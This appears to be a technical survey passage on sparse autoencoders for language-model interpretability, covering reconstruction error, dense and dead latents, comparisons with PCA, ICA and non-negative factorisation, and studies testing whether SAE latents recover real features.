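SAEs never rebuild activations perfectly. Bricken and colleagues replaced the one-layer model's MLP activations with reconstructions from the SAE with 4,096 latents. The model's loss rose 21 per cent as much as it would if they set the activations to zero. With an SAE with 131,072 latents, it rose only 5.5 per cent as much.

If the missing part consisted only of rare features, larger SAEs would eventually capture it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original vector to get the error, then checked how well a linear function of the original vector could predict it. Depending on the SAE, the function predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. We would expect this if the SAE had missed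 whole directions, since the part of a vector along a missing direction is a linear function of the vector.

In the middle layers they studied, the rest of the error, which they call nonlinear, stayed about the same size as SAEs got wider, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error, and the one trained on the nonlinear part had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents. Yet putting either part into the model increased the model's loss in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's performance, and a bigger dictionary may never remove it, although the claim about bigger dictionaries extrapolates from the sizes they tested.

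The example with three directions shows one way nonlinear error can arise. The error is zero for d₁ alone and for d₂ alone, but (0.25, 0.43) for their sum. A linear function that is zero for both would also be zero for their sum. The dictionary here contains every direction, so the error comes from the encoder. In real SAEs, the encoder seems to account for a small part of the nonlinear error, which fell only slightly when Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search. Some of what the model stores may not be a sum of a few directions.

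### Latents that are active on most tokens

The sparsity rules limit how many latents are active at once, but they don't prevent the same latent from being active on nearly every token. SAEs usually contain some dense latents, which are active on at least 10 per cent of tokens and are hard to label from examples.

Dense latents come from something in the residual stream, rather than being a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* by removing from Gemma 2 2B's activations every direction that an SAE's dense latents used. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

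Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is information a model needs at every token. Others lay in directions that barely affect the scores for individual tokens. Removing one such pair made the model's prediction more certain, but this effect was much smaller when the researchers held the scale of the final normalisation fixed. The pair therefore seems to work by adding length to the vector, so that normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

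A third group of latents had no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used such pairs to steer the model, then asked another language model which latent's examples the output resembled. The judgements were unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. If these latents are features, their labels hold only within one text, and the usual labelling method does not allow for that.

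McDougall and colleagues instead add a penalty that specifically targets latents active too often. The disagreement is partly about what SAEs are for. The retraining experiment makes it hard to dismiss what dense latents represent, but a pair of opposite latents is an awkward way to represent a single continuous scale, and someone who wants a readable dictionary might reasonably prefer one without dense latents.

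### Outlier dimensions and dead latents

Several 2026 papers show that large activation values still affect what an SAE learns, even though looking for directions was supposed to keep SAEs from depending on arbitrary properties of individual dimensions, such as their size.

They can kill latents before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder's dot product for latent i into two parts, where μ is the average activation vector:

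wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's initial weight on that dimension is 0.01, the dimension adds about 10 to the latent's input, and the latent is active on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the dimension subtracts about 10, and the latent is never active. ReLU then passes no gradient back, so training can't update that latent's encoder weights.

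They measure the severity by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of the dimensions' standard deviations. If the second part of the sum is roughly Gaussian, the share of latents that are dead at the start under ReLU is Φ(−4.26/γ) for a sample of 100,000 tokens, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero for γ = 1, 20 per cent for γ = 5 and 39 per cent for γ = 15, and it can never exceed half. TopK can leave many more latents dead, because the ones best aligned with μ are selected every time. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the limit is 99.2 per cent.

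Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never made the top k and 0.82 with the share that were dead because of ReLU. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures, subtracting μ from the activations before training reduced the initial share of dead latents from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. Without this step, the SAE's bias b_dec has to learn μ, which can take too long. In tests with a very high γ, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

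The problem is most severe in biological and vision models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. GPT-2 had a γ below 1 despite its outlier dimensions, perhaps because those dimensions also vary a lot from token to token. So outliers may not explain why 65 per cent of the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE were dead. Dead latents can have other causes, and that SAE may have had more latents than its training could use.

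### Long vectors and cosine scoring

The length of an activation vector matters too. If one vector is three times as long as another in the same direction, all its dot products are three times as large, so under BatchTopK it can take places from shorter vectors that match the latents better. The language model normalises each vector before its blocks use it, so it mostly responds to direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026) tested this in *Size Doesn't Matter* by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

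They replaced the encoder's dot product with

sᵢ = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + b_enc,ᵢ

where x is the vector after subtracting b_dec, and a and b are learned numbers. With a = 1 this is the ordinary dot product, apart from a constant factor. With a = 0, length makes no difference. Training on activations from Qwen3-8B settled on a = 0.26. When each latent had its own a, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

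The new SAEs explained 77 per cent of the variance, the same as a standard SAE, but their latents matched human concepts better. Naihin and Stambler chose the single latent that best predicted the answer for each of eight classification tasks. The average accuracy was 67 per cent for the standard SAE and 81 per cent for the version with a separate value of a for each latent. Much of the gain came from latents with no counterpart in the standard SAE. The standard SAE also had latents that the new one lacked, but these were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of vectors as on the shortest quarter, so they seem to have detected length.

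Cosine scoring did not make the average latent easier to understand. A language model rated about a fifth of 1,000 latents from each SAE as interpretable. The standard SAE also did better on sentiment, where a vector's length may carry information about the text. Its reconstructions of the longest quarter of vectors were reportedly 9.5 times as long as the originals, which is hard to reconcile with 77 per cent of variance explained overall unless the two calculations treated those vectors differently.

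### When one direction dominates the score

Massive activations can also distort the scores researchers use to judge SAEs. In the middle layers of several models, they stretch the activations so far in one direction that it accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of all variance. If it accounts for 99.9 per cent, an SAE that rebuilds it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.97 per cent of the total. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The effect is usually milder in released SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share roughly doubles when the dominant direction is left out.

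The dominant direction also changes which latents look important. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set each one to zero. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents in one SAE had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

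For example, an SAE can rebuild the vector (6, 0) exactly from one latent with direction (1, 0) and value 6, or from two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 5. TopK does not penalise large values, so different runs settle on different solutions. If we then set the first of the two latents to zero, the result is (3, −4), which has a large error in the second coordinate, where the original vector was zero. The removed latent looks vital mainly because it was cancelling the other one in that coordinate. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

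An L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, whose total is 6, than for the pair, whose total is 10. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6 to 95 per cent. The L1 penalty, which TopK was meant to improve on, shrinks values, but it can also make latents more consistent between runs.

Alternatively, one can remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. This raised the share of recurring top latents to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. The dictionary as a whole improved much less, and only 44 to 68 per cent of its latents had a close match in another run.

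## Principal components, independent components and non-negative factors

The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan removed before training their SAEs is the first principal component of the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from 1901, and Barez and colleagues recount that Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative factorisation are also older than SAEs for language models. All three methods learn directions from unlabelled activations, but they make different assumptions about which directions are meaningful.

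### Two features, three methods

PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most across tokens, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Using these directions to interpret a network assumes that the directions with the most variance are the meaningful ones.

Suppose activation vectors have two dimensions and the model represents two features, in the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Each feature is present on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the other and always at the same strength. If we scale each feature's variance to 1, the covariance matrix is d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The principal components are its eigenvectors, (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), and the variances along them are its eigenvalues, 1.6 and 0.4.

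| | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reading along the first principal component | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reading along the second principal component | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Position after whitening | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The first component lies halfway between the features and responds equally to both, so it would seem polysemantic to anyone labelling it from examples. It accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. The first k principal components reconstruct the data at least as accurately as any other fixed set of k directions, which makes PCA good for compression, but the directions it finds need not match any feature.

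ICA assumes that features are statistically independent and that their distributions are not Gaussian. It starts by whitening the data, which means dividing the reading along each principal component by its standard deviation. In the example, this puts the two features at right angles. The variance is now the same in every direction, so ICA has to use the shape of the distribution to find the features. By the central limit theorem, a reading that mixes many independent features tends towards a Gaussian, so the least Gaussian directions are the most likely to be single features.

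Kurtosis shows how this works. A feature present on 1 per cent of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 95. In the whitened space, readings along a direction at angle θ to one of the two features have an excess kurtosis of 95(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is 95 along either feature and 47.5 halfway between them, where the principal components lie. For an equal mixture of 100 such features, it is 0.95.

Non-negative factorisation assumes that features only add. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung popularised it in 1999 by applying it to pictures of faces, where it found parts such as eyes and noses. No part can cancel another, so each has to be something present in the picture. In the example, non-negativity rules out the principal components, because rebuilding d₁ takes −0.45 of the second one. It allows the true directions, but also (1, 0) and (0, 1), or any other pair that encloses both features. Non-negativity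 alone therefore doesn't determine the directions, so researchers usually add a sparsity rule.

### Heavy tails with the directions kept

ICA relies on heavy tails, which also appeared in the pooled histograms, but it measures them along one direction at a time, over many tokens. Whitening equalizes the variances first, so the tails can't be heavy merely because some dimensions vary more than others, as they can in a pool. ICA also keeps the weights that define each direction, so a researcher can look up which tokens produced the extreme values. Unlike pooled values, the components don't depend on the model's axes.

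PCA and standard ICA can return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, because both require directions at right angles. Principal components are at right angles in the original space. Standard ICA requires the components' values to be uncorrelated, which puts the directions at right angles in the whitened space, though not necessarily in the original one.

The earlier SAE example had three feature directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. If those features are independent and equally common, the variance and kurtosis are the same in every direction, so neither PCA nor kurtosis-based ICA can single out any direction. With another measure of non-Gaussianity, ICA could still return at most two of the three. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report that Huben and colleagues built on, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge gave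 this limit as a reason to try sparse dictionaries. Non-negative factorisation doesn't have this limit, because its factors don't have to be at right angles in any space.

### SAEs against the older methods

The first version of the paper by Huben and colleagues, from 2023, compared SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and the original dimensions. The main test used the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 512 dimensions, and SAEs with 1,024 latents. The researchers scored 150 directions from each method using the usual labelling procedure, in which GPT-4 described each direction from five 64-token fragments and GPT-3.5 predicted its activations on ten others, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

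SAE latents scored far higher on average than any alternative in the early layers. ICA was the best of the others and did about as well as the SAE in layer 4. In layer 5, the last, the SAE had hardly any advantage. The original dimensions were no easier to interpret than random directions. Huben and colleagues published these averages only as a graph, so the sizes of the gaps are approximate.

They suggested that ICA was the best of the alternatives because interference from other features is roughly Gaussian, which makes real features stand out by their heavy tails. Across SAE latents, though, kurtosis correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in a table).

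An SAE latent is active only above a threshold, which could make it easier to describe than a principal component that is active on half of all tokens. To test this, the researchers kept only the strongest PCA and ICA components on each token, matching the SAE's average number of active latents. This closed only a small part of the gap. SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions were also about as interpretable as larger ones, so the SAEs' advantage in this test did not come from having more directions than dimensions. A larger dictionary can still describe more of the activations.

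A 2023 forum post on the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, describes a weakness in the scoring method. Suppose a direction's values on two tokens are 8 and 10 in a fragment full of numbers, and 0 and 2 in a random fragment. The description "numbers" leads to predictions of 10, 10, 0 and 0. These have a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values, although the description doesn't explain how the values vary within either fragment. In layer 2 of the residual stream, this weakness made the original dimensions look as interpretable as SAE latents. The latents scored higher when the post evaluated strong and random fragments separately. Huben and colleagues repeated their comparison with random fragments only, and SAEs still scored highest, particularly in early layers.

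The same post reports that in an MLP block with 2,048 neurons, about the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable. The remaining principal components and the ICA components were no more interpretable than single neurons.

Huben and colleagues also tested whether editing activations along the directions could change a prediction. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", in which the model has to supply a name from earlier in the text. They then replaced the activations along selected directions with those from a sentence containing a different name. With SAE latents, they needed fewer directions and smaller edits than with principal components to bring the model's output just as close to its output for the other sentence. The SAEs' imperfect reconstructions limited how close the output could get. The experiment did not include ICA.

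More recent results also favour SAEs over PCA for reconstruction. In 2026, Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with 64 active latents to PCA with 64 components. They left out the first principal component, which massive activations can dominate. The SAEs missed 12 to 33 per cent of the remaining variance, and PCA missed more, even in an adaptive version. The SAEs had four times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, so they could use a more suitable 64 for each vector.

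### ICA on newer models

Huben and colleagues may have underestimated ICA. Their ICA implementation was slow, so they fitted it to about 4 million residual-stream vectors, fewer than most of their SAEs were trained on. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that standard ICA software also works poorly on language-model activations, because a few very long vectors can dominate the fit and the usual stopping rule rejects a whole layer if even one component has not converged.

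Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to the same length before whitening and accepted a layer once 95 per cent of its components had converged. With a million vectors per layer from GPT-2-small, the standard procedure worked on two of the twelve layers and theirs on ten. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded, so some layers had far fewer components than dimensions.

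To test whether people can interpret ICA components, annotators tried to label a sample of 50 settled components from each of GPT-2-small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence, after testing each label on sentences written to activate the component and on similar sentences that should not. For instance, a component labelled "gaming language" had a value of 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, and 0.16 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. A second expert judged 121 of the 127 labels supported and six partly supported. This is good evidence that ICA components are interpretable, but it does not show that they are more interpretable than SAE latents, which did not go through the same audit.

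The ICA components overlap only partly with SAE latents. For the median audited component in each model, the closest SAE direction had a cosine similarity of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.2 expected by chance in dictionaries of this size. The two methods therefore often find related directions, but seldom the same one. Components and latents can also differ in how long they stay active. In a sentence about a bank, one ICA component stayed active through "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas SAE latents tended to peak at a single token.

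On classification tasks limited to a few components or latents, ICA did about as well as public SAEs and better than PCA. Liu and Han also removed the components or latents most closely associated with one topic and measured the effect on classifiers for that topic and for others. When they removed only a few, ICA was more selective than the SAEs. When they removed more, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better, as one would expect, because ICA has far fewer components and the same number is a much larger share of them. Liu and Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings.

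ICA's main attraction is that it takes less computation to fit than an SAE. *Gemma Scope* reports that each of its SAEs needed 4 to 16 billion training tokens, and that the whole suite took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A researcher could fit ICA first and train SAEs only for the layers that look interesting.

Because ICA favors heavy tails, it has more trouble separating features that depend on a whole paragraph or are active on a large share of tokens, which have lighter tails. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs before it becomes active. In all three models, components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The components with the highest kurtosis thus tend to detect particular words or short phrases.

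The number of components also still can't exceed the number of dimensions. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a sparsity assumption to a related method so that it can look for more concepts than there are dimensions. The resulting network is much like an SAE, with a linear encoder and decoder, but it imposes sparsity on estimated probabilities of concepts.

### Factors built from groups of neurons

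Ordinary non-negative factorisation needs data without negative numbers, and neurons in many current models can have negative activations. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, therefore used a semi-non-negative version:

A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

The matrix A holds the MLP activations, with one row per neuron and one column per token. Each of the k columns of Z is a feature, a set of weights on neurons that can be negative. Each entry of Y is the amount of one feature in one token, so the tokens that define a feature can be read directly from Y. The algorithm alternates between solving for Z by least squares and multiplying each entry of Y by a non-negative factor. For the larger models, it also sets all but the largest 1 per cent of each feature's weights to zero.

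That last step adds the assumption that a feature is a small group of neurons, which is reasonable given the MLP block's privileged basis.

Shafran and colleagues tested features from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by steering. They amplified one feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how fluent the text was and how well it expressed the feature's concept. The factorisation did better than public SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about the concept. It was about as good as the SAEs at detecting concepts in new sentences.

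The steering was still weak in absolute terms. In the best Llama layer, the combined score for concept and fluency averaged 0.45 out of 2, even though the researchers tried several steering strengths and both signs and kept the best result. The comparison with public SAEs is also uneven. The factorisation learned about 100 features from 200 sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts, while the SAE latents were a random sample from dictionaries trained on general text. SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same sentences did worse than the factorisation, but their training was unstable because there was so little data. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA because earlier studies had found them weaker than SAEs, though Liu and Han's later results cast some doubt on that finding for ICA.

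The method is most informative about how neurons combine. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group raised the scores of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying only Monday's own neurons raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores of the other six. A neuron in the core group would seem hard to interpret if studied alone, but it has a clear role within the group.

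Shafran and colleagues tested at most 500 features at a time, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for the tens of thousands in a typical SAE. The same three researchers and others have since tried a method closer to PCA in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026). They divide activation space into many Gaussian regions and find the main directions of variation within each one. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, this method often steered the models better than SAEs did.

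## Do sparse autoencoders recover real features?

The comparisons of SAEs with older methods depend on scores for reconstruction, interpretability and steering. These scores don't directly measure whether an SAE has found the features a model uses, because nobody has a list of those features to check against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to address this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they had chosen, and compared SAEs for real language models with versions in which one part stayed random.

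### A test with known features

One experiment used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. Every SAE had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, which matched the number of true features and their sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

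In one version of the test, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 vectors to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features in real models. The table gives the share of features that each design recovered. A Matryoshka SAE trains the first part of its list of latents to rebuild the vector without using the rest.

| | Equal frequencies | Varied frequencies |
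|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |

The three designs that failed still explained about 67 per cent of the variance when features had equal frequencies and 71 per cent when the frequencies varied, which would normally count as reasonably good. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, so it must have rebuilt the vectors from a different set of directions.

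When features varied in frequency, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. The frequencies were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity. This helps explain how reconstruction can look good when most features are missing.

The test is harder than a real layer in at least one respect, which is that more inactive features look active by chance. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1. If 20 features are active at strength 1, these overlaps add up, and the reading along an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have a reading above 1, twice the number of active features. The same calculation for 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active, gives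 only about 5.

The test is too easy in another respect, because its features occur independently, while real ones are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated it on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, although all explained at least 77 per cent of the variance.

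### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted SAEs alongside each normal one:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random latent directions and learns only when to activate each latent.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights and learns the thresholds and the latent directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its latent directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

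The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier can identify a concept from one or five latents; guessing would give 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces latent values for one entity with those for another. For example, an edit to "Paris" should make the model place the city in Japan but still say its people speak French.

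| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best restricted SAE on each measure. These scored 0.87 against the fully trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single restricted SAE achieved all three scores, so the claim that they "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it explained significantly more variance in all 30. On real activations, TopK SAEs showed a similar pattern to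 the others, despite their success on the artificial data.

Half of the editing score is for changing the target attribute and half is for leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, not zero. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.49 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and was no better than guessing at probing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.53. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore a weak result, and only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on this measure.

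Latents in a soft-frozen decoder can still learn to track real features, even though each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Suppose a latent starts in direction r, and the model has a feature f at right angles to it. Training can move the latent to 0.8r + 0.6f. Its cosine similarity with f is then only 0.6, so it would fail the recovery criterion in the artificial test, but the encoder can still learn to activate it exactly when f is present. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any given feature, but a latent can track a feature without being that close to it. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves less room for learning, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score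 from 0.66 to 0.64.

The frozen decoder is better evidence against the probing metric, because its directions really are random. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will usually correlate with a concept, and a trained encoder can improve the match. A good probing score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the latent's direction.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design also report scores for the three restricted versions. The findings don't show that the latents of fully trained SAEs are meaningless.

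### Features of the data or of the model?

An SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing can also produce latents with good descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each SAE with the usual labelling method. For the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained models. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control where every token received a new random embedding each time it occurred.

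Even a random transformer turns the same token into similar vectors, so an SAE can learn an easily described latent for that token. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. So the SAEs had found something more abstract in the trained models, but the average interpretability score did not reflect it.

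An SAE could describe its data instead of the model's computation even when the model is fully trained. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue this in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which explain statistical patterns in the vectors, from features of the model, which later layers use.

One of their examples has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn blue, red, square and circle, with two latents active for each object. It could also learn one latent for each combination, with only one active for each object. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training for sparsity favours the second, even though no later layer uses "blue square" as a single feature.

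Steering might not reveal the mistake, because adding the "blue square" latent changes both colour and shape, so the model's output would change as the label predicts. The Apollo researchers suggest choosing features based on how the model uses its activations, as transcoders partly do, or decomposing the weights instead of the activations. Their examples show that the problem is possible, but not how common it is in real models.

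### Splitting and absorption

The preference for fewer active latents has a related effect on features that form a hierarchy. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that occur only when a broader feature also occurs.

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" instead of "mathematics". One public SAE for Gemma-2-2B has one latent for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L". Splitting does little harm if a researcher finds all the narrower latents.

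Absorption is harder to notice, because a latent seems to represent a general concept but does not activate in some specific cases. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors s and w, so its vector for "short" contains s + w. With one latent for each direction, both have an activation of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2. If the latent for "short" instead points along s + w, it can reconstruct the vector equally well by itself with an activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short".

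Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE from Gemma Scope. The "starts with S" latent was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". The latent for "short" pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did, but it was about five times as active on that token, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had little effect when they first removed the latent's "starts with S" component.

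They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It also appeared in a toy model with exactly as many latents as features, so a shortage of latents is not its only cause. Anyone who relied on a single latent to detect deception, for example, could miss cases that a more specific latent had absorbed.

### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs found a model's true features, two training runs should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M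 shared 42 per cent of their roughly 33,000 latents, and SAEs trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their 131,000.

In each of nine SAEs trained on activations from the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions, so a single training run misses some interpretable latents. The overlap between SAEs fell with dictionary size and rose with training time.

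In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, to see which latents recur across runs. They compared only decoder directions. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

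Unstable latents in different runs also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional region of activation space. This would happen if several features lay in one plane, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well and each run could learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So two SAEs can capture much of the same information even when their latents don't match.

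The stability of latents also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which average interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable.

But a latent can be stable without matching a real feature. PCA always gives the same components for the same data, whether or not they match features. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, 81 per cent of latents were stable, against 52 per cent in TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents, but the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance (83 against 89 per cent). The L1 penalty also encourages absorption, so it could produce the same distorted latents in every run.

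### Atomic features

A more optimistic account comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each activation vector from at most K features out of a fixed list, with directions distinct enough to tell any small group of features apart. Under these assumptions, they prove that an SAE with m latents recovers every feature i for which

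pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the probability that feature i is active, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more features meet the condition, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak when the probabilities have a long tail. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², for example, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of m. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

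Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents, compared with at most 15 per cent, and usually near zero, for principal components.

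The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Suppose a model has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one latent for these features learns a blend that is active for any pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately. Peng and colleagues saw this pattern for words beginning with "a". A small SAE had one general latent, medium-sized ones had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the largest had a general latent as well as the narrower ones. When they allowed more latents to be active, the medium-sized SAEs kept the general feature, which suggests that overly strict sparsity was the main cause of its loss.

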